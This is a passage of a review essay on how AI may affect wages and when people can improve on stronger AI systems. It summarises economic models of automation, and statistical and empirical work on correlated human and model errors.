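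Both Restrepo and Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two paths. Prices are some evidence of which limit matters more, because in Restrepo's model the value of compute falls steadily on the compute-limited path and jumps when a new algorithm gives compute a new use. Epoch AI reports that the cost of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, when demand for coding agents was growing very quickly. That fits a jump from a new use better than it fits the compute-limited path, though one price rise is weak evidence.

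Compute could delay the automation of some jobs for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that, for some tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. Costs on the tests that Epoch AI tracks have fallen much faster than that, but those tests don't include the work of installing equipment, such as cameras in a bakery.

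### Korinek and Suh's ranking of tasks

Whether wages collapse before machines can do everything depends partly on how much work is difficult for machines. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break jobs into tiny tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a student's expression, and rank them by the compute a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground ranks high, though people find it easy. As compute grows, machines can do every task up to a rising threshold.

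Automation raises wages by replacing scarce people with plentiful machines, which increases productivity, but it lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. Suppose there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The wage is 1 with no automation and peaks at about 6.7 when machines can do 83 per cent of tasks. It then falls by 85 per cent, returning to 1 when machines can do 10/11 of tasks (91 per cent). Output has grown elevenfold by then, and labour is no scarcer in its tasks than capital is in its own, so a unit of each earns the same.

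More capital postpones the fall in wages because it makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, which they simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Unbounded | Keep rising, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded, with full automation in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
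| Aggressive AGI | Bounded, with full automation in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks fall quickly, but an unbounded tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If complexity is bounded, no amount of saving prevents wages from collapsing. Wages can also collapse when complexity is unbounded. With the paper's parameters, wages grow fastest when the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 9 per cent a year. If it shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, automation outpaces investment and wages collapse, even though some tasks always remain for people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, also warns that wages can collapse if automation moves too quickly.

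The amount of compute that human tasks require may be bounded, because brains have finite computing power. New occupations don't refute this, because they may only recombine old tasks. Korinek and Suh give the example of writing prompts for an AI system, which involves deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before such systems existed.

Nottingham argues in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages give firms a reason to automate the work that still pays well, an objection that applies even if complexity is unbounded. Korinek and Suh's threshold rises at a fixed rate regardless of wages. If it rose faster when human work became expensive, the business-as-usual scenario would be less secure than it appears.

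Both models also assume that everyone finds work at some wage. *Economists* might instead expect unemployment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates the loss of labour income into lost jobs and lower earnings in the jobs that remain.

### Whether total wages can fall

Restrepo's more hopeful result is that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as before, they would make 1 per cent of the old output, given constant returns to scale. If that were more than they earned in the AGI economy, leaving would be profitable, and in a competitive market they would already have left. So they must earn at least that much by staying.

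Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which compute does no work. In Korinek and Suh's simulations without technical progress or scarce land, the wage collapses to 0.5, exactly what it would be with no automation. But their starting economy is already 61 per cent automated, and its wage works out at about 1.4. Workers could therefore lose almost two-thirds of their pay without contradicting Restrepo's result. Thompson and colleagues consider a gain for workers "much less assured" when the comparison is with today's partly automated economy.

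Restrepo's argument can start from such an economy if people in the zone also get their share of the existing machines. The argument then shows that the combined income of workers and the owners of those machines does not fall. In Korinek and Suh's numbers, that income rises from 2.1 to 2.8 while the workers' part falls from 1.4 to 0.5, so workers who owned the machines would have a higher total income than before.

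The guarantee fails if land or energy is scarce, even for Restrepo's original comparison. People in the zone would have to outbid data centres for land to farm and build on. Restrepo concedes this, but replies that AGI should help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise. A worker who rents could still be worse off, because wages could fall even if that total rises.

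Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10 per cent of income. With this resource, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce by year 25. Each new machine has less of the fixed resource to work with, which lowers both the return on machines and the wage. The wage eventually settles at 0.14, far below the 0.5 it would reach under full automation without the fixed resource.

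How much a wage can buy also depends on rents. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) examines an economy in which automated goods become cheap while the supply of something like land stays fixed. Rents rise exactly when total spending on the automated goods falls. Suppose a household spends $600 a month on these goods and their price halves. If it buys only slightly more and spends $350, it has $250 more to bid for housing, and so do its neighbours. If it buys three times as much, it spends $900 and has $300 less for housing.

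Faster technical progress would help workers. When Restrepo lets compute also do scientific research, better technology raises the output of both people and machines. To take invented figures, if compute grows by 20 per cent a year and technology by 10 per cent, output grows by about 30 per cent and wages by 10 per cent. Labour's share of income still tends to zero, but workers get richer. Korinek and Suh also find that automated research can restart wage growth after wages collapse. They expect fixed resources to slow both production and research eventually, but their paper doesn't model automated research and fixed resources together.

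Epoch AI's essay on wages includes a guess that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of crashing below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, government payments or charity. In Restrepo's economy most income goes to the owners of compute, so he suggests taxing that income to fund a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns.

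## Economic models in which some work stays human

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income vanishes because compute keeps growing and can do every kind of work. Economists who expect better for workers doubt one of these assumptions. Some think compute will stay scarce, or that people will keep finding new uses for it. Others think some jobs will always require a person, or that machines will lack data that people get from living.

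### Scarce compute

In March 2024, Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion that humans could still have well-paid jobs because of comparative advantage. In his example, an hour's worth of compute produces $1,000 of value as a doctor but $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so the compute should go to engineering and the patient should see a human doctor, even though the human produces only $200.

This works because AI needs scarce compute and the doctor doesn't. But people also need energy and land. Cars replaced horses in cities, even though feed had become cheaper, because cars made better use of the land under the stables and the time people spent looking after horses. Smith fears that the owners of AI could likewise outbid people for energy, and so for food. When he reposted the essay on Noahpinion two years later, he added that readers could take it as a case for laws that stop data centres from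 using too much energy and land.

The usual objection is that compute will become too cheap for its opportunity cost to matter. Smith replies that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises spending on AI's best uses and so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. That may be true of total compute, but a worker's pay depends on the value of a single unit. In the invented economy of designs and inspections, that value and the wage both stopped rising once compute passed 1,000 units, though output kept growing.

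Limiting compute would not have raised pay in that economy either. With a cap of 100 units, the wage would have stayed at 0.50 instead of rising to 1.58. A cap would help workers there only if data centres were taking land or energy that people needed, which is the narrower claim in Smith's repost.

In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange, the blogger Steve Newman questioned whether compute would stay scarce. He asked why an owner who cared only about wealth would support human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith had cited Rock's Law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman answered that companies could keep building previous-generation factories, and Smith agreed. They both concluded that people will have plenty of work if nature or governments limit AI, and that otherwise someone will have to redistribute wealth.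 Smith added that neither limits nor redistribution would be necessary if some skills remained exclusively human.

In an earlier post, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman points out that workers also use up valuable inputs. Labour is the only input in Ricardo's example, so even an inefficient worker adds something. But suppose a machine can turn a length of fabric into a $300 suit using $20 of compute (invented figures). If fabric is scarce, the owners of such machines will bid its price up to $280. A human tailor who makes a $250 suit from it loses $30 even before wages. Newman also thinks that explaining a job to a person will often take longer than having AI do it, and that the remaining jobs may change too fast for people to retrain. Smith shares the worry about retraining, and imagines machines taking over medicine and the work returning to people ten years later,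 after medical schools have declined.

### Scarce problems

Smith assumes that spare compute will always have valuable uses. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) models what happens if it doesn't. It builds on *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), where work consists of solving problems and people differ in what they know. A person with knowledge $z$ can solve a fraction $z$ of the problems she meets, and each solution is worth 1. When she gets stuck, she can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes up some of the helper's time. Every AI agent has the same knowledge, $z_{AI}$, so more compute adds agents without making them more knowledgeable.

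For example, suppose AI can solve 80 per cent of problems, each request for help takes half a unit of the helper's time, and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. An AI agent gets stuck on a fifth of its problems, so one person can support ten agents. A person who can solve 95 per cent of problems raises each agent's expected output by 0.15 and earns 1.5, compared with 0.95 working alone. A person who can solve only 20 per cent gets help from AI instead. Together they solve 80 per cent, and after paying for the AI's time the person keeps 0.48, compared with 0.20 working alone.

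These wages are based on the assumption that there are more problems than the available compute can attempt. Garicano calls compute scarce in this case, while Ide and Talamàs call it abundant because they compare it with human time. If compute outgrows the supply of problems, the result depends on whether AI is autonomous, meaning it can complete a job without a human doing any part of it.

| Situation | Rent of compute | Price of a problem to work on | Who earns |
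|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is scarce | $z_{AI}$ | 0 | Owners of compute, and workers at every level of knowledge |
| Compute is plentiful and AI is autonomous | 0 | $z_{AI}$ | Owners of the problems, and people who know more than AI |
| Compute is plentiful but each job needs a person | 0 | 0 | Workers only, with smaller differences in pay |

Here, the owner of a problem is whoever controls access to the work, such as a firm with customers. In the second situation, everyone who knows less than AI is unemployed, and their number grows as AI improves.

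Garicano thinks firms can avoid that outcome by creating more problems. Let $C$ be the cost of turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the job, supplying data and checking the result. If $C < z_{AI}$, each new task is worth more than it costs to set up, so firms keep creating tasks until all the compute is busy. Compute then earns

$$r = z_{AI} - C,$$

and human time keeps a positive value. If $C$ is at least $z_{AI}$, firms stop creating tasks and the rent falls to zero. Garicano therefore recommends lowering $C$ through better access to data, verification, liability rules and payment systems.

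A positive value can still be small. If $C$ is 0.5 in the example above, the rent of compute is 0.3 and the less knowledgeable worker's pay falls from 0.48 to 0.18.

A bigger weakness is that each solved problem in the model is worth 1, no matter how many problems firms have already solved. A household may pay a lot for its first legal check of a lease but nothing for its tenth. With $z_{AI} = 0.8$ and $C = 0.5$, firms stop creating tasks once the value of a solution falls below 0.625, and additional compute goes unused. The condition therefore has to hold for the next task as well as for today's, so people have to keep finding new wants about as fast as companies build data centres.

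### Jobs that require a person

The last row of the table is the best case for workers, and Garicano illustrates it with radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later an AI system beat radiologists on some tests, yet by 2025 demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to unusual cases and legal liability, which kept a person in every job.

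Both of those reasons can weaken, because better systems handle more unusual cases and governments can change liability law. Governments would have a motive to change it, since Ide and Talamàs show that total output is higher when AI can work alone. Requiring a person helps the least knowledgeable workers most, because AI can advise them but can't take their jobs, and it leaves the rest of the economy worse off. Physical jobs are also protected, but Ide and Talamàs expect that robots running AI may one day do construction and care for people.

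### Uneven AI

People may also keep a role because AI is much better at some things than at others. In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026), each problem has two dimensions, and solving it takes enough knowledge in both. AI has more knowledge than people in one dimension and less in the other. Nobody can tell in advance who will succeed, so AI tries first and passes the problems it can't solve to a person.

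A numerical example from the paper has 100 problems: 10 that both AI and a person can solve, 30 that only AI can solve, 20 that only the person can solve, and 40 that neither can solve. The person receives the 60 problems AI can't solve and solves 20 of them. Her wage equals her success rate of 33 per cent, which is slightly higher than the 30 per cent she would manage on unsorted problems.

Now suppose that AI improves where it was weak, and learns to solve 9 of her 20 problems and 22 of the 40 that neither could solve. She now receives 29 problems and solves 11, so her wage rises to 38 per cent. AI has taken over almost half the work that only she could do, but she also receives far fewer problems that she can't solve. If AI had learned to solve only 16 of the 40, she would have solved 11 out of 35 and her wage would have fallen to 31 per cent.

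When team complementarity is measured by the team's lead over AI alone, a shrinking lead doesn't prove that an hour of human work is losing value. In the example where the wage rises, the lead shrinks from 20 percentage points to 11.

This favourable result depends on the person and AI working together poorly. If they can combine what each knows, they already solve some of the problems that neither could solve alone. Improving AI in its weak dimension then only removes cases where the person was useful, so the person's wage always falls. In a draft from January 2026, Ide and Talamàs concluded that with such teamwork, and with people strong enough in their own dimension, labour income is highest when AI is excellent in one dimension and as weak as possible in the other. Developers are trying to make AI strong in both dimensions. Once AI matches people in its weak dimension too, people can't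 solve any of the problems it would refer to them.

### Data that machines lack

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, tries to identify work that AI can never take over. In his model people and AI learn in the same way and differ only in compute and data. Some skills come from records such as books, code and transcripts. Others come from first-hand experience, such as sensing that a student has stopped listening. An AI system's skill is

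$$s = \bar{s}\,(1 - e^{-\gamma X Q}),$$

where $X$ is its data, $Q$ its compute, $\bar{s}$ the highest skill it can reach and $\gamma$ a constant. With some data, skill approaches its ceiling as compute grows. Wong assumes that AI has no first-hand data at all, so $X = 0$ for that skill and no amount of compute helps.

Whether this protects a job depends on how the two skills combine. When a doctor tells a patient about a cancer diagnosis, medical knowledge and the ability to read the patient each make the other more useful. One version of Wong's formula for such tasks is

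$$q = \frac{2}{1/s_D + 1/s_H},$$

where $s_D$ is skill from records and $s_H$ is skill from experience. As $s_H$ approaches zero, so does output $q$, however large $s_D$ becomes. In customer service, by contrast, a correct answer can make up for a lack of empathy. With a version of the formula that allows this, an AI system with 100 units of the first skill and none of the second still produces 25 units of output. Machines eventually take over tasks of this kind, and the others stay human at any price of compute.

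Wong expects pay for first-hand skill to rise for the same reason that haircuts and schooling have become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. People spend a growing share of their income on what only people can supply as AI makes everything else cheap. In his main simulation, where half of all tasks stay human, the real price of first-hand skill rises to about 4.5 times its starting level. The price of ordinary cognitive skill falls by 6 per cent and then rises to 3.3 times its starting level, because the human tasks still require some of it. Doctors, for example, still need medical knowledge. If the human tasks depended mainly on cognitive skill, it would instead end up 36 per cent more expensive than first-hand skill.

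The size of the gain is very uncertain. The price of first-hand skill rises fifteenfold when only a quarter of tasks stay human, and 2.6-fold when 65 per cent do. Pay is therefore highest when few tasks are protected, but the gain would disappear if none were. Smith noticed the same fragility in Korinek and Suh's scenarios, where wages depend on whether the last few tasks remain human.

Wong also assumes that one agent does each whole task, so in the model a nurse without a medical degree can't deliver a diagnosis using knowledge supplied by AI. If she could, the doctor's training would lose much of its value, and pay would converge as in Garicano's third situation.

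To see where the protected work might be, Wong scored 746 American occupations on how much they involve caring for, coordinating and influencing people. High-scoring jobs also tend to score high on published measures of AI exposure, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.54. Most of that correlation disappears once he adjusts for the jobs' cognitive demands. The exposure measures therefore put nurses and teachers in the same group as office clerks and paralegals, though Wong expects AI to affect them very differently.

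However, the index doesn't identify which jobs are safe, because it measures how much a job involves other people, not whether AI could make the human part unnecessary. Customer service representatives score high on it, yet Wong's paper opens with an IKEA chatbot that came to resolve about 47 per cent of customers' enquiries. IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as design consultants, a job that also involves working with people.

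### Could machines get the missing data?

Wong's result holds permanently only if $X$ is exactly zero. His equation multiplies data by compute, so an AI system with a thousandth of the data would need a thousand times the compute to reach the same skill, and it would eventually reach it if compute kept getting cheaper. Learning is harder in practice than the equation implies, because models gain less and less from training repeatedly on a small collection, but even a modest supply of suitable data would make the barrier temporary.

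Wong says that records preserve what experience produces but not the experience itself. Records do leave out a teacher's private feelings, but cameras and microphones can pick up the posture, face and voice by which she notices that a student is bored. They can also record what she does next and whether the student starts working again. A system trained on many such lessons might learn to respond well without feeling anything. Similarly, force sensors on instruments could record some of what a surgeon feels through her hands. Ide and Talamàs start from roughly the opposite premise to Wong's, that AI can learn from examples what people know how to do but can't write down.

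Simulation looks less promising, because no rule determines whether a grieving family feels comforted, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won. AI systems could still learn from their own conversations with real people, though slowly and at some risk to those people. Privacy is another obstacle, because few patients would want a company to record them hearing the worst news of their lives. These are good reasons to expect such data to stay scarce for years, but they don't rule out collecting it eventually.

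Some patients may insist on a doctor who has sat with dying people, even if a machine would say the same words. This preference about who does the job could preserve human work after the data gap has closed, but Wong's model doesn't include it.

Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace an hour of any kind of human work. Smith accepts that assumption and relies on limits to compute, energy or land to keep some work human. Wong rejects it and assumes that no amount of compute can replace some of the work people do. Garicano does the same for jobs that need a human act.

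## When a person can improve on a stronger machine: the statistical theory

Smith, Wong and Garicano all look for work that people will do instead of machines. A person might also keep working with a machine that can do the whole job better than they can, if the two together make fewer mistakes than the machine alone. This is possible only if the person has information the machine lacks, or at least makes mistakes on different cases. Someone also has to be able to tell which answer to trust.

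### Overturning a 95 per cent answer

Suppose that a person and an AI system answer a yes-or-no question from independent evidence, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. The correct way to combine their judgements is to convert each probability $p$ to log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

then add the log-odds if they agree and subtract them if they disagree. An AI system that is always 95 per cent sure has log-odds of 2.94, and a person who is 70 per cent sure has 0.85. If they disagree, the difference is about 2.1 in the AI system's favour, so its answer is still 89 per cent likely to be right. The person's doubt may be a good reason to order another test, but it never overturns the answer.

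Suppose that on one case in ten the person notices something decisive and is 99 per cent sure, and is right on 99 per cent of those cases. Their log-odds are then 4.60, which outweighs the AI system's 2.94. If the team follows the person on those cases and the AI system on the rest, its accuracy rises from 95 to 95.4 per cent. The person alone would be right on only about 73 per cent of all cases.

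A better AI system that is always 99.5 per cent sure has log-odds of 5.29, so the person's 4.60 is now too low to overturn its answer, although the person knows as much as before. If their evidence were also independent, four people who were each 70 per cent sure could together overturn the first AI system, but it would take seven to overturn the second.

The example understates what a person can add, because it assumes the AI system has the same confidence in every answer. A real system that is right 99.5 per cent of the time may assign a probability of only 60 per cent (a log-odds of 0.41) to a few of its answers. If a person disagrees with one of those answers and is 70 per cent sure, the person's answer should prevail. The system's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the person is more confident than the system in the cases where the system's confidence is low.

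Independent evidence can also matter when neither judge's opinion alone would justify acting. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other has not yet given an opinion, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If their errors are independent, a second flag raises the chance to 83.1 per cent, which could well justify treatment. But if both read the same X-ray and the same shadow misled them, the second flag would add very little.

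### Overlapping information

The same framework models what happens when people miss this distinction. The person and the AI system each judge some quantity by averaging many small clues about it. The person already has a share $\lambda$ of the AI system's clues. But they treat the AI system's judgement as independent of their own, a common mistake called correlation neglect, so they count the shared clues twice.

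Let $\tau_0$ be the information available before anyone looks at the case, and $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ the information in the person's and the AI system's clues. (Formally these are precisions, or inverse variances.) The team's expected squared error is

$$L_{HAI} = \frac{1}{S}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{S}\right),$$

where $S$ is the sum of all three amounts of information. If no clues overlapped, the error would be $1/S$, and the second term in the brackets is the penalty for the overlap. The person alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI system alone has $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$.

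Comparing the three errors gives two thresholds. The AI system improves the person's judgement once $\tau_A$ exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$. If fewer than half of its clues overlap with the person's, this threshold is negative, so even a weak AI system helps. Above a second, more complicated threshold, the AI system does better without the person. The table shows both thresholds when $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$, so an AI system with $\tau_A = 1.0$ has the same amount of information as the person.

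| Share of the AI system's clues that the person already has | It starts to help the person at | It does better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | any strength | 3.1 |
| 50% | any strength | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Team complementarity is possible only between the two thresholds, after the AI system becomes good enough to help and before it becomes good enough to replace the person. Greater overlap narrows that range from both ends. In this example it closes at 75 per cent, and in general it closes at

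$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}.$$

Beyond that point the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI system alone.

Under the framework, $\lambda$ should stay roughly constant within a field as AI improves. If each new system draws more clues at random from the same pool, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in the same proportion. This stops being true when the pool itself grows, as it would if hospitals began to record consultations.

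Replacement happens in this model only because people count clues twice. Someone who allowed for the overlap perfectly would always improve on the AI system if they had at least one clue it lacked, but the improvement shrinks quickly as $\tau_A$ grows. Even with no overlap, this ideal person would reduce the AI system's error by a third when $\tau_A$ is 1, by 8 per cent when it is 10 and by 1 per cent when it is 100, which an employer could reasonably decide isn't worth a salary.

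### Who is right when they disagree

If a team accepts every answer on which the person and the AI system agree, only the disagreements can make it better or worse than either of them. It follows from the definitions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that such a team beats the AI system only if

$$\Pr(\text{person right, AI wrong, team right}) > \Pr(\text{person wrong, AI right, team wrong}).$$

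The person's good corrections have to outnumber their bad ones. In the example with 95 per cent, good corrections occur in about 0.5 per cent of all cases and bad ones in about 0.1 per cent, which gives the gain of 0.4 points.

Psychologists call cases where a person has good reason to correct a prediction "broken leg" cases, after an example from Paul Meehl. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight as usual, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. Such cases are uncommon, so the person has to be selective about making corrections. But people who work with a much better machine can stop correcting it altogether. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* calls this a "dominance trap" and reports it from clinical case studies.

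Without further knowledge, a person who overrules the machine only when very sure can still make its answers worse, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) show in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assume that every judge is calibrated, meaning that when a judge is 99 per cent sure, the judge is right 99 per cent of the time. Suppose that out of 10,000 cases, the person is 99 per cent sure on 1,000 and wrong on 10 of those. The AI system is 95 per cent sure on every case and makes 500 mistakes, all of them among the other 9,000 cases. The two disagree on 10 of the 1,000 cases, and the person is wrong each time. Following the person on those 1,000 cases would therefore lose 10 correct answers and gain none, even though both judges are calibrated.

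The theorem itself concerns any fixed rule $C$ that turns the judges' probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every possible situation, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate judge. That is a low standard, but they prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same judge $k$:

$$C(p_1,\dots,p_n) = \text{round}(p_k) \quad \text{whenever every } p_i \text{ is strictly between 0 and 1}.$$

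Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident judge are therefore all unreliable in this sense, because each will sometimes do worse than every judge involved. A reliable rule may follow another judge only when that judge is completely certain, not just 99 per cent sure, because a calibrated judge who is certain is never wrong.

The theorem means that confidence alone can't guarantee that joint work will succeed, not that joint work usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two things that can help. One is independence, which the log-odds example assumed, and the other is a record of who was right when the judges disagreed. For a person working with AI, that record goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

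Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider someone who has no such record. They ask when a person who doesn't know how good an AI system is can still be certain to gain from using it. If the AI system's predictions have at least some minimum connection to the truth, it is enough that its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires

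$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the truth and $\phi_H$ is the person's judgement of it. The number $\gamma$ is the largest covariance the person thinks possible between their own errors and the AI system's, and $\delta$ is the smallest covariance they think possible between the AI system's predictions and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's judgements that is error. This share is smaller for a better judge, who can therefore be sure of a gain only if their errors have less in common with the AI system's.

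The same mathematics applies when the owner of a good AI system is deciding whether to add a person of unknown ability. The better the AI system is, the less the person's errors can resemble its own if adding the person is to help. On forecasting benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

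### How much correlation is too much

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an impossibility theorem for any rule that combines a person's answer with an AI system's, using the confidence behind each. According to the theorem, a rule can outperform the better of the two only if the correlation $\rho$ between their mistakes is below a threshold $\rho^*$. Above the threshold, the two tend to disagree when both are nearly guessing, so their confidence doesn't help in choosing between their answers. Among 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, those below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and those above it showed no gain distinguishable from zero.

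The idea of a threshold is more useful than the formula for it. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only near 50 per cent accuracy, and for accurate or unequal judges the threshold also depends on how well each can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If the person and the AI system have the same accuracy $a$, the formula becomes $a^2/(1-a)$, which is about equal to $a$ when both are barely better than a coin toss. At 62 per cent accuracy it passes 1, and since no correlation can exceed 1, it places no limit on the correlation between more accurate judges. Guo and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their text, where the correlation between near-perfect judges must be almost zero for the person to help. The formula is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether a person can help a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time.

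The theorem also leaves out discussion, which can lead a team to an answer that neither member started with. For example, a doctor might mention that the patient has been abroad, and the AI system might then suggest a disease that neither had considered. Guo and colleagues accept that such exchanges may produce larger gains than their limits allow.

The correlation between two judges' mistakes can be misleading when one judge is much better than the other. If an AI system is right on 95 per cent of cases and a person on 70 per cent, the correlation can't exceed 0.35. It reaches 0.35 when the person is wrong on every case the AI system gets wrong, and so can't correct any of its mistakes. Two equally good judges with the same correlation could each correct many of the other's mistakes. A safer measure is how often the person is right when the AI system is wrong.

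### Whether errors are becoming more alike

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI, such as judging whether an agent's plan is dangerous. Committees of three people answered 62.5 per cent correctly, and Anthropic's Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 per cent, so someone who picked the right answer whenever either gave it would have scored 78.0 per cent.

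People also had more to add than a second AI model did. The mistakes of people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent. If a model gets 99.5 per cent of questions right, people can improve on its answers to at most 0.5 per cent of them. People also made up for fewer of Sonnet's mistakes when they saw its suggestions. Committees that saw them were right on 20.6 per cent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 per cent for committees working unaided.

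Other tasks show a similar gap. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and models at detecting fake legal evidence. Models tended to get the same images right as each other, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, but the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

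Models are becoming more alike as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend after removing the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

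This limits what an owner can gain by buying a second opinion from another machine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were each answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. But a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Whether models are also becoming more like people is much less clear. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested how well 45 vision models recognised objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those overlapped with people in which images they got wrong as much as people overlapped with each other. All four were among the newest commercial models, so the best systems may be becoming more like people. Across all 45, however, accuracy only weakly predicted how similar a model's mistakes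 were to people's.

The evidence from language models is also mixed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how hard *New York Times* word puzzles were for people and for models. The correlation stayed near 0.3 as one family of models grew larger, and was about 0.4 for stronger commercial models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were no better at predicting which exam questions students find difficult, and that the models agreed far more with each other than with the students' results.

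How much a person can improve on a stronger model depends a good deal on the kind of task. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. The test's designers wrote the questions to make models fail, so the contrast may be sharper than in ordinary work. For everyday reasoning about cause and effect, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and 46 openly available models had trouble with similar questions, including pairs that differed by a single word, so a person checking a model's reasoning would tend to miss the same mistakes.

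On this evidence, a person is often a better partner for a model than another model is, and this relative advantage could grow if models keep becoming more alike. But as the model improves, any partner has fewer mistakes left to correct.

### Whether beating the best member is the right test

Ferrario and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't treat team complementarity as the standard of success. They start from reliabilism, the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. A patient who receives a diagnosis wants to know whether this doctor and this AI system, working together, usually get such diagnoses right. If the team has outperformed both its members in the past, that is one kind of evidence that it is reliable. Other kinds include tests at other hospitals, staff training and whether anyone checks the results after a software update.

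Their clearest argument that complementarity isn't necessary is the case of a perfect AI system. No team can outperform a system that makes no mistakes, so every team would fail the test, including a doctor who passed on the system's answers unchanged. That doctor's patients would still have every reason to believe the diagnosis. Complementarity isn't sufficient either, because an average can hide harm to a minority. For example, a team might do better overall than either the doctor or the AI system alone, but worse than the AI system for patients with darker skin.

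Ferrario and colleagues are right about what the patient needs to know, but a hospital deciding whether to keep the doctor needs to know what the doctor contributes. When the AI system is perfect, the team is reliable because of the machine and the doctor adds nothing to its accuracy, so that example is a poor argument for keeping the doctor. The hospital may still want a doctor to take legal responsibility or to notice if the machine breaks down, but it would need separate evidence that the doctor does those things well. To find out whether a person improves the answers, it has to compare the team with the machine alone.

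In a later paper, *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) examines a much stricter test, in which the team must do better than an imaginary judge who picks the better of the person's answer and the AI system's in every case. He proves that a team can never pass by choosing between the two answers, however well it chooses. When the question is yes or no, it can't pass by averaging the person's and the system's probabilities either.

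This test measures well how much useful knowledge a team wastes, but it is too strict for deciding whether to include a person. On the questions Shi and colleagues used, the imaginary judge scores 78.0 per cent. A team that scored 75 per cent would fail the test, although it would have eliminated more than a quarter of the machine's mistakes.

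## Controlled experiments on people working with AI

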